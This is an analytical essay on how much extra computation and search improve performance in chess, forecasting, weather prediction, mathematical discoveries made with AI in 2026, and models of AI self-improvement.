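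Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the quality of moves directly by having a chess program count top grandmasters' blunders, defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The players took about three minutes a move in classical games and less than 30 seconds in the rapid games of the Monaco tournament, where they also played blindfold games without seeing the pieces. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) rechecked the Monaco games with a stronger program and added later tournaments.

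| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | not tested | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | not tested | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst called the rise in blunders from classical to rapid games substantial and took it as evidence for the role of search. Gobet answered that a 36.5% rise was small given that players had less than a sixth of the time. At about 49 moves a side, the rise means one extra blunder every five or six games, counting both players. If only one of two equal players had to hurry, that player would make an extra blunder in about one game in eleven. If each extra blunder loses between half a point and a full point, the hurried player plays about 30 to 60 Elo points weaker, which is roughly in line with the Kasparov matches. The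 true loss is probably larger because, as Gobet also points out, this method catches only gross mistakes, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones.

Gobet argued that if search were the key to skill, cutting it by a factor of six should have weakened play more than it did. The experiments with engines make that argument look weak. Stockfish depends on search, yet version 14 gained only 64 to 183 Elo points from eight times as much thinking time. When returns to search are logarithmic, a player can lose most of its search and still play well. So a small loss under time pressure shows that the last few minutes of thought add little, but not how well the player would do with no search at all.

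The later Monaco games suggest that practice may make up for having less time to think. Blunders in rapid games fell by 19% between the two periods, although the players had about as long to think in both. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that players had got used to deciding faster because the World Chess Federation shortened ordinary games from 2000 onwards. But the later players may simply have been better. The average rating in the tournament rose by about 100 points, which Jeremic and colleagues attribute to a general rise in ratings.

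### When more thinking helps

De Groot's finding that strong players search little more than weaker ones may be partly due to the positions he chose. In a small study, Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used positions that required more calculation and found that stronger players searched more moves and looked further ahead. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) used a chess engine to compare the quality of the moves players first preferred with that of the moves they finally chose. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly on their first ideas, on easy problems as well as hard ones. However, these were tactical problems with one clearly best move, where calculation should help most.

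In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined how much the position matters. They took two middlegame positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, Stockfish chooses the same move whether it looks 1 ply ahead or 15. In the other, the deeper search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Each player had between 1 and 15 minutes per game, sometimes with a few seconds added after every move.

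Players with more time found better moves only in the second position, and even there the improvement levelled off. Weaker players gained most, because stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games. That fits the view that experts recognise much of what novices have to work out. People choose how fast a game to play, so those who play slow games may differ in other ways, but Kuperwajs and colleagues found much the same results when they looked at how much time remained on the clock. Two positions are also very few to generalise from.

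Ashton Anderson and colleagues measured the difficulty of a chess position as the share of available moves that were blunders. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that this measure could predict errors better than the player's strength or the time available.

### Planning depth in a new game

The most detailed evidence for search comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The study used a game that was new to the players. Two people take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 possible positions, too many to memorise, but it is simple enough for a computer model to imitate how people play.

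The model works like a small guided search. It scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, explores the most promising lines first and drops those that look bad. It also misses some patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. The researchers adjusted the model to match each person's moves as closely as possible, then read off how many steps ahead the person planned, how often they overlooked a pattern, and how accurately they judged each pattern's value.

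Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, improved by 90 Elo points, give or take 26, and came to plan about one step deeper. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, minus about 7 for slightly worse judgement of patterns. That leaves about 15 points unexplained. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they did not plan deeper by taking longer.

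The same changes appeared among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games. They too gained about 90 points between games 1–20 and games 81–100, and came to plan nearly one step deeper. But their judgement of patterns also improved, from well below that of the people in the laboratory to about the same level. So whether practice seems to improve search or the heuristic depends partly on how good the heuristic was to begin with.

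These planning depths were inferred from a model that correctly predicted only about 41% of people's moves in one experiment. Its estimates of four to six steps are higher than players report. The estimates fall if the model can stop searching once its choice is unlikely to change, but they still increase with practice. Gobet and Waters (2023) also note in *Searching for answers* that the game is relatively simple. Chess has far more patterns to learn, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of them to matter more there.

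Another experiment gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. This is the closest the human studies come to testing raw computing power, because it changed the time but not the training. With 20 seconds, people planned about 0.6 of a step deeper than with 5, but they played no better, and the measured trend was slightly downward. Allowing for the margin of error, two doublings of thinking time added at most about 17 Elo points. Judging by the model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

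### How recognition makes search cheaper

These results suggest that recognition and search work together. In a memory test, experienced players of the new game were better at rebuilding specifically the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues infer that sharper recognition lets a player evaluate positions faster, and so plan deeper in the same time.

Gobet had argued for a similar link in chess, including in *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, a reply he wrote with Simon. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, he describes templates, which are large chunks with slots for details that vary from game to game. Templates help a player store a position quickly and keep it clear in mind while calculating.

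Gobet's computer model of this theory, called SEARCH, uses patterns at every position it searches, including the first. In a version with 150,000 chunks, which is meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62% of the moves it considers come from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. Better patterns produce moves automatically, which lets the search go deeper, but they also give reliable evaluations, which lets it stop sooner. In simulations the first effect is stronger, and average depth grows as a power of skill. De Groot's players could therefore have differed greatly in skill while their searches looked much alike.

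### Experts outside games

Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make decisions under pressure. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises his account, called recognition-primed decision-making. An expert first recognises a situation as typical, for example an ordinary garage fire. The expert then knows what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. The expert needs to work out what is going on only if the situation is unfamiliar, and does so by imagining how it arose and what each action would do. It is mostly novices who compare all the options carefully, and they often do badly because they don't know which facts matter.

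In Klein's best-known example, a lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire, but it had little effect. The room was hotter than a small fire should have made it, and oddly quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He could not say at the time why he gave the order, and first attributed it to extrasensory perception. He explained it only in a later interview, and people can misremember their own reasons. Still, the case shows how recognition could work without any search, since the lieutenant only had to notice that the fire did not behave like a kitchen fire, without imagining one in the basement.

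Many experienced people have no such skill. Sotala cites a list by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was known for research on the errors of intuitive judgement, tried in 2009 to agree on what separates the two groups. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trustworthy if two conditions hold:

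- The field has stable relationships between the signs an expert can see and what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

They judged that medicine and firefighting meet the first condition fairly well, and that individual stock prices and long-term political forecasts hardly meet it at all. Skill is also possible in a partly random field such as poker, where good decisions lose many hands but win more over time.

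Philip Tetlock followed political experts for fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, quoted in an earlier version of the paper (Sotala 2016), attributed this to the subject rather than the experts. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

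### Superforecasters

Over shorter periods, some people forecast political events much better than others. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile launch by a given date. The organisers called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors of the probabilities for "yes" and "no", so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. The last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the right answer on every question to get the same score.

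| | Brier score | Same as always giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other forecasters, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than other forecasters were 100 days before. A newspaper column reported that they beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret data by about 30%. Sotala advises caution about that figure, which came from an unnamed participant and which the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied.

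Superforecasters usually had no special knowledge of the subject. They broke each question into parts and investigated them separately. One of them, Bill Flack, had to forecast whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find the poison polonium. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival and contamination after death. This search had only a handful of branches, and for each he asked what else would have to be true.

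### Sotala's argument

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that combinatorial explosion means that every improvement in prediction takes exponentially more computation. Sotala uses superforecasters as a counterexample. They had many questions to answer, and some spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people did. Yet they could predict events three times as far ahead as others with the same accuracy. Sotala infers that considering modestly more factors could improve predictions greatly.

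In a second example, from Klein, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment and could not work out any sequence of events. According to Klein, people can seldom handle more than about three causes and six steps when they imagine how something will unfold, perhaps because of limited working memory. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. An AI that could combine so many factors flexibly might therefore predict much better than people, although Sotala says the size of the advantage is unclear.

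The evidence for this inference is thin, since nobody counted the factors that either group of forecasters considered. Sotala estimates the number from the time some of them had. If the estimate is right, superforecasters considered about as many factors as everyone else, so their accuracy must have come from something else, such as choosing or weighing factors better. That would weaken the conclusion, because it would be evidence for a better heuristic rather than a slightly larger search. The Polish example has the same problem, because a professor who can work out how three variables affect one another knows much more than the name of a third variable.

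The threefold difference in distance may also make the gap look larger than it is, because a moderate lead in accuracy becomes a large lead in days if accuracy declines slowly with distance. For example, if Brier scores get worse by 0.05 for every 100 days, a group whose scores are 0.12 better at every distance (the overall gap in the first year) does better at 300 days than the others do at 100.

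Then there are the other ways in which the two groups differed:

- *Selection.* The organisers picked superforecasters for their accuracy in the first year, so some of that year's lead was luck, just as the winner of best-of-N tends to be a candidate that the judge has overrated. Luck can't explain why they did so well again in the second year, but they may also have been cleverer, better informed or more willing to work.
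- *Practice.* By the second year they had received a year of feedback. The questions had changed too, so part of the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 may reflect easier questions.
- *Teamwork.* Superforecasters shared information with one another. Among forecasters with similar training, those in teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than those working alone in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second. The first-year difference is close to the whole gap of 0.12 between superforecasters and the rest.

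A weaker version of Sotala's argument still holds despite these objections. People with similar brains and similar amounts of time differ greatly in how well they predict, so better prediction does not always require exponentially more computation. This answers the critics' general claim, but not their narrower one about chaotic systems such as the weather. It also does not show how much a machine would gain from considering ten times as many factors.

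### From people to machines

All of these studies compare people whose brains have roughly the same speed and capacity. Thinking time is the only kind of computing power that researchers can easily vary, and even blitz chess reduces it only about twentyfold, whereas the tests of the chess engine Houdini covered a 2,000-fold range. Sotala tries to look beyond the range found among humans by comparing human and chimpanzee brains, but species differ in much more than brain size.

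People may also use extra time poorly for reasons that don't apply to every machine. They forget lines they have already examined, and their attention wanders. At Monaco, grandmasters blundered 25% more often in blindfold games than in rapid ones in the first period and 44% more often in the second, although they had slightly more time. Having to keep the position in mind did about as much harm as losing five sixths of their thinking time. A chess program keeps an exact record of the position and can store what it has already searched, so the flat results from people given 5 to 20 seconds probably understate what such a program would gain from extra time. The contrast with language models is less clear, because they can also drift from the problem or repeat themselves during long reasoning.

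Adding memory chips would not necessarily fix such problems. Sotala notes that human working memory is not like computer memory, and that differences between people may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. If so, better working memory depends partly on better software.

A grandmaster considers perhaps 100 continuations, while an engine examines millions of positions. Gobet pointed out in 2003 that programs needed searches many orders of magnitude larger than a person's to play equally well. Leela now combines a fast search with a guide comparable to a grandmaster's. No human study could have measured that combination, because researchers can't make a grandmaster search a thousand times as much.

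Among the findings on human experts, Kahneman and Klein's conditions probably carry over best to machines, because they concern the subject being learned as much as the learner. A system that learns from experience also needs signs that reliably predict outcomes, and feedback that shows when it was wrong. More computing power can't create regularities that the subject lacks, or shorten the five years it takes to check a five-year forecast.

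## Long-run records from computing and recent AI discoveries

Historical records of computing cover a far wider range of compute than experiments on people or chess engines do. Between 1956 and 2017, the computers that forecast the weather for the United States government became nearly a trillion times as powerful. Over such a range, even very slow returns to compute should be visible. But many other things improved over the same decades, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate.

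### Five fields over several decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of compute and performance in five fields:

- *Chess.* Programs from 1957 to 2019, with compute measured in positions examined per second. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from computer championships after that.
- *Go.* Programs since 1990, rated by their games against people.
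- *Weather.* The errors of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in predicting daily high and low temperatures.
- *Protein folding.* A score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the real one.
- *Oil.* The share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded.

They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, so the slope is the gain from ten times as much compute. They also fitted a power law, which economists usually assume. The last two columns show how much of the variation in performance each fit explains.

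| Field | Observations | Gain from 10× compute | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 80% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 63% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 92% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 88% |
| Oil drilling | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 78% |

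Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains required exponential growth in compute. Chess programs improved by about 38 Elo points a year while their compute grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, 38% growth corresponds to 34 points a year. Falling hardware prices kept this growth affordable. If prices stopped falling, each further gain of 242 points would cost about ten times as much as the one before.

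The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues could extract compute figures from only five of the roughly 200 papers they reviewed. With so few observations, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 11 points. Two of the five are versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which differ in design as well as in compute.

The oil result is weaker still. With constant compute, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. Once this trend is removed, compute appears to add 43 points per tenfold increase. But BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at that rate would have added 228 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. Both estimated effects are too large to be believed over the whole period, and they mostly cancel each other. The researchers had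 planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

Go has the most observations and the most scatter. Programs typically fell about 400 Elo points above or below the trend line. Going by the line's slope, a gain of 400 points takes 40 times the compute, so factors other than compute evidently mattered a great deal.

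Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol as IBM's Deep Blue had used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and possibly much more. But Go has about 10^237 times as many possible sequences of moves as chess, so the number of possibilities was almost useless for predicting how much compute Go would need.

### How much credit compute deserves

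In a regression like this, the slope for compute includes the effect of anything else that improved alongside it. Suppose that ten times the compute really adds *a* points to a chess program's rating, and that better algorithms add *g* points a year. If compute grows by *r* tenfold steps a year and both trends are steady, the fitted slope is

a + g / r

In chess, r was about 0.14. If better algorithms added 10 points a year, the true gain from ten times the compute would be 171 points instead of 242. If they added 20 points a year, it would be 99. (Errors in the compute figures would bias the slope the other way, because noise in the input flattens a fitted line.)

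It is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of other changes over time in the chess data, because compute grew so steadily. The calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in chess compute, and compute accounts for the same share of the variation in chess ratings. So Thompson and colleagues seem wrong to read the 88% for ratings as compute's contribution relative to everything else.

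Algorithms probably contributed a lot. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did with 480 specialised processors. In integer programming too, better algorithms contributed more than faster machines.

Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can test whether a faster computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They add that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that compute helped, but they don't show how much it helped.

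They also acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use it. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what decades of investment achieved, but a poor measure of how much a particular program would gain from a faster machine. Their results for chess work out to 73 Elo points per doubling of compute. When engines played copies of themselves, the gain per doubling ranged from about 300 points on tiny compute budgets to about 30 on large ones.

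### Straight line or power law

The contrast with economic theory is less clear than it first appears, because the power laws fit about as well as the straight lines, and in Go the power law fits better. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one describes performance and the other its logarithm. The fitted exponents range from 0.02 to 0.11, and a power law with such a small exponent looks almost like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

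The power-law fit means little for chess and Go, because Elo ratings have no true zero and their logarithms depend on an arbitrary starting point.

Temperature errors do have a true zero, so the choice between the curves matters for weather. In 2017, NOAA's three-day forecasts were off by 3.0°F on average. Halving that error would take about 35,000 times as much compute if the straight line holds, and about 300 million times as much if the power law does. The curves are nearly indistinguishable over the past half-century, yet these estimates differ by a factor of more than 8,000. The straight line also implies perfect forecasts after roughly a billionfold increase in compute, so it can't hold indefinitely.

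### Finer grids and chaos

Weather forecasting has two quite different costs, and compute pays for only one of them.

A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each box affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes gives eight times as many, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that this takes eight times as much computation. The leading European centre's boxes shrank from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If their other dimensions had shrunk in proportion, this would have taken about 13,000 times as much computation. A common goal is a model with 1 km boxes and more detailed physics, which would take another 2,000-fold increase.

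Computation grows as the cube of the grid's resolution, so each doubling of compute makes the grid about 26% finer, however fine it already is. Resolution therefore follows a power law in compute. Refining the grid takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't cause a combinatorial explosion.

Chaos also makes longer forecasts harder, because small errors in the initial measurements grow over time. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once they reach 16 times their current starting size, which takes eight days. Each halving of the initial error adds two days, so a 16-day forecast needs initial errors one sixteenth as large. If each halving takes four times as many measurements, the 16-day forecast needs 256 times as many.

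This calculation doesn't include compute. A perfect model on an infinitely fast computer would still drift away from the real weather because it would start from slightly wrong conditions. Sotala likewise notes that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, which limits long-range accuracy. Forecasters use compute to estimate the uncertainty by running a model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting points. The spread of the results indicates how much to trust the forecast, but not which starting point was right.

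According to the fitted lines, NOAA's recent errors rise by about half a degree for each extra day ahead. Forecasting one more day ahead at the same accuracy therefore went with roughly 30 times as much compute, or about eight years of growth at NOAA's usual rate. But measurements also improved over this period, and forecasters now have more than 10,000 surface stations, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and over 200 satellites. The regression attributes any gains from better measurements to compute.

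Compute also seems to reduce forecast error by a smaller percentage at longer range. According to the power laws, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 8% three days ahead and 5% seven days ahead. Chaos would produce this pattern, though the seven-day figure is based on fewer observations.

### Does unpredictability limit intelligence?

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, used these difficulties to argue about intelligence in general. Exact simulation takes exponentially more computation as it becomes more detailed, and simplified models introduce errors that accumulate. When predicting far enough ahead, uncertainty dominates and more computing power "doesn't help you in this instance". Good decisions depend on predictions, so Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, much as there is a limit to how precisely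 parts can be machined.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may be far from them. A limit also doesn't imply that a machine would take a long time to go from below human ability to well above it.

Weather forecasting supports this reply. Weather is a standard example of chaos, yet the error in NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, so the forecasters of 1972 can't have been close to the limit. The computation needed for a more detailed weather simulation grows cubically, so more detail does not always require exponentially more computation.

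Lawrence's argument also applies mainly to plans that must be fixed in advance. A system that can observe results and adjust needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Still, Sotala's reply gives no estimate of how far away the limit is, and it surely varies by subject. In subjects where long-term forecasters already do no better than newspaper readers, there may be little room for improvement.

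### Mathematical discoveries of 2026

Mathematics has no measurement errors, and a computer can check every step of a proof of any length. This makes mathematics one of the best subjects for a system that searches. In 2026, AI systems solved several of its famous open problems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the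 right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Few people expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this problem might come in 2050.

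Blind search could never have found such a proof. With just two options for each line, there would be 2^17,000,000 candidates, a number with more than five million digits. This count is a simplification, since lines of code are not independent choices and many are routine. But the result shows that a search can find a very long solution when it has good guidance and can check its steps.

Humans provided some of the guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), an article on MoveTheNeedle.news, reports Alpöge's account of steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes months of repeated work with the model.

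The discovery about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths needed much less human help. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long conjectured that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

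The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, and a list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new 3SUM method became twice as fast, even ignoring its overheads. The result matters because researchers had used the conjectures to explain why they had not found faster methods for many other problems. It does not affect P ≠ NP, because both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms. But it is a reason to be careful about treating any unproven conjecture as a limit on what a better search could find.

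The algorithm adapts an older method of multiplying matrices so that it computes only the entries it needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, but they started from different algebraic identities than the one Claude chose, which worked.

### What is known about compute and attempts

There is no compute figure for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used, according to *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis. It did prove a weaker result, raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from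 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography. In one session, the model was asked to check and improve certain constructions, but it found the new algorithm instead. The session used 16 million output tokens with no human input, about a third of the 50 million tokens per task in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't report how many other problems or sessions produced nothing.

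The most detailed figures concern another Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they can. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, quotes the company's account, in which OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its agents reached the Navier–Stokes result after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. The whole effort used about 300 billion, more than half of them on the other problems. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), in The Straits Times, puts the number of agents at 10,000.

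Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million and the tokens for the 3SUM session about $800, although different models did the work.

Even these figures may understate what the Navier–Stokes solution required. OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem is solvable can make it worth searching much longer. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it had not seen their work but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

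Of these cases, only the search for elliptic curves of high rank has a count of candidates. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. The record rank was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when it rose to 29. Claude then beat that record within days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, and by November the record had reached 32.

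A high rank is easy to verify once someone has found the points. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation of a curve found by Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, followed by 32 independent points. Finding such a curve is much harder. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves. They found three of rank at least 32.

| Result | Compute or candidates | Known attempts |
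|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Months of guided work, and an earlier failure |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 16 million output tokens | One successful session, others unknown |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion output tokens | One of several problems tried together |
| Rank at least 32 | About 10^19 curves | Three curves found |

### Reach and the rate of return

A solved problem shows what a particular system could do with a certain amount of compute and human help. But measuring the return on compute requires comparing results at different levels of compute, including the failures.

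The amount of computing needed per discovery depends on how many attempts failed. If the 3SUM session was the only one of its kind, the discovery took 16 million output tokens. If 999 similar sessions on comparable problems found nothing, it took 16 billion. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres. (Williams gives the number of results as 706.) They would imply a much higher success rate if OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000.

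Even an exact success rate at one budget would not show how much extra compute would help. Suppose a model solves 1% of open problems using 16 million tokens on each. With ten times as many tokens, it might solve 2% or 50%, and a success at the smaller budget is equally likely in both cases.

Comparing one discovery with another gives only weak evidence of how much extra compute helps. The Navier–Stokes result took about 8,000 times as many tokens as the 3SUM result, but the problems, models and methods were all different. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in one attempt and later succeeded, but the model, the human guidance and the compute may all have changed in between.

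The elliptic curves come closest to showing a rate of return on compute. Searchers have found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31, but only three of rank at least 32. If these counts came from the same search, raising the rank by one or two took roughly a thousand times as many candidates. We would expect returns that slow from more compute with the same guide. All the new records come from a technique that Elkies developed in 2006, which looks for curves on a particular kind of surface. Li has since found several more suitable surfaces, but Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, sees no hint that anyone has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

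A laboratory could measure the rate for mathematics more directly by fixing a list of open problems in advance, giving the same model several compute budgets for each, and publishing the failures along with the proofs. Lean could check the answers, so the main expense would be the unsuccessful runs.

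## Arguments about self-improving systems

An AI system that finds better algorithms can also look for better ways to build AI. If each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, progress could speed up with every round. But finding improvements is itself a search, and they tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. People disagree about which effect would be stronger.

### Good's intelligence explosion

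The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

The conclusion also needs an assumption about the size of the steps. If each generation is 10% more able than the last, fifty generations multiply ability by about 117. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%, however many generations follow. Good (1962) seems to have expected easy steps. He guessed that going from a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the cost many times, but that a "baby Newton and better" would then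 cost only a small percentage more.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

### The growth equation

We can put most of the dispute into one equation. Let x be the ability of an AI system and f(x) the rate at which a system of that ability raises x:

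dx/dt = f(x)

A common choice is f(x) = x^r. If r = 1, a system twice as able adds twice as much ability per year, and growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, x grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−r)). If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the table, every system starts at x = 1 and initially improves at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

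| f(x) | x at time 1 | x at time 10 | x at time 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln x | 2.5 | 35 | 620 | about t log t |
| x^0.5 | 2.3 | 36 | 2,601 | t² |
| x^0.9 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 26 billion | t^10 |
| x | 2.7 | 22,026 | 10^43 | exponential |
| x^1.1 | 2.9 | infinite | | runaway |

No real system becomes infinitely able. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), people who use such models typically expect them to fail before that point, but the models could still describe a long stretch of growth. The question is also hard to settle by observation, because the systems in the table with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about 10% at time 1.

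### Design as a search problem

An early version of the objection appeared in January 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum on future technology. Anders Sandberg had asked how much effort it would take to build an AI twice as intelligent as one that took effort E: half as much, the same, twice as much, or E². Finney (1999) argued in the thread *Paths to Uploading* that E² was plausible, because any organism faces a search tree of possible actions and looking twice as deep squares the effort.

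Finney thought that a heuristic that prunes n times better would let a system search n times deeper, but would be much harder to find. This overstates the benefit if "n times better" means dividing the branching factor by n. In chess, dividing the branching factor by about six, from 35 to 6, only doubles the depth.

Ed Felten made a more empirical argument on the Princeton CITP blog, based on the straight-line rise in chess ratings. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, x, bring only linear gains in its performance as a designer, f(x). Then f(x) is proportional to log x, and intelligence grows over time t like t log t, "barely more than linear". Felten found this very plausible but said that nobody can know for sure, and that believers in an explosion have the burden of proof.

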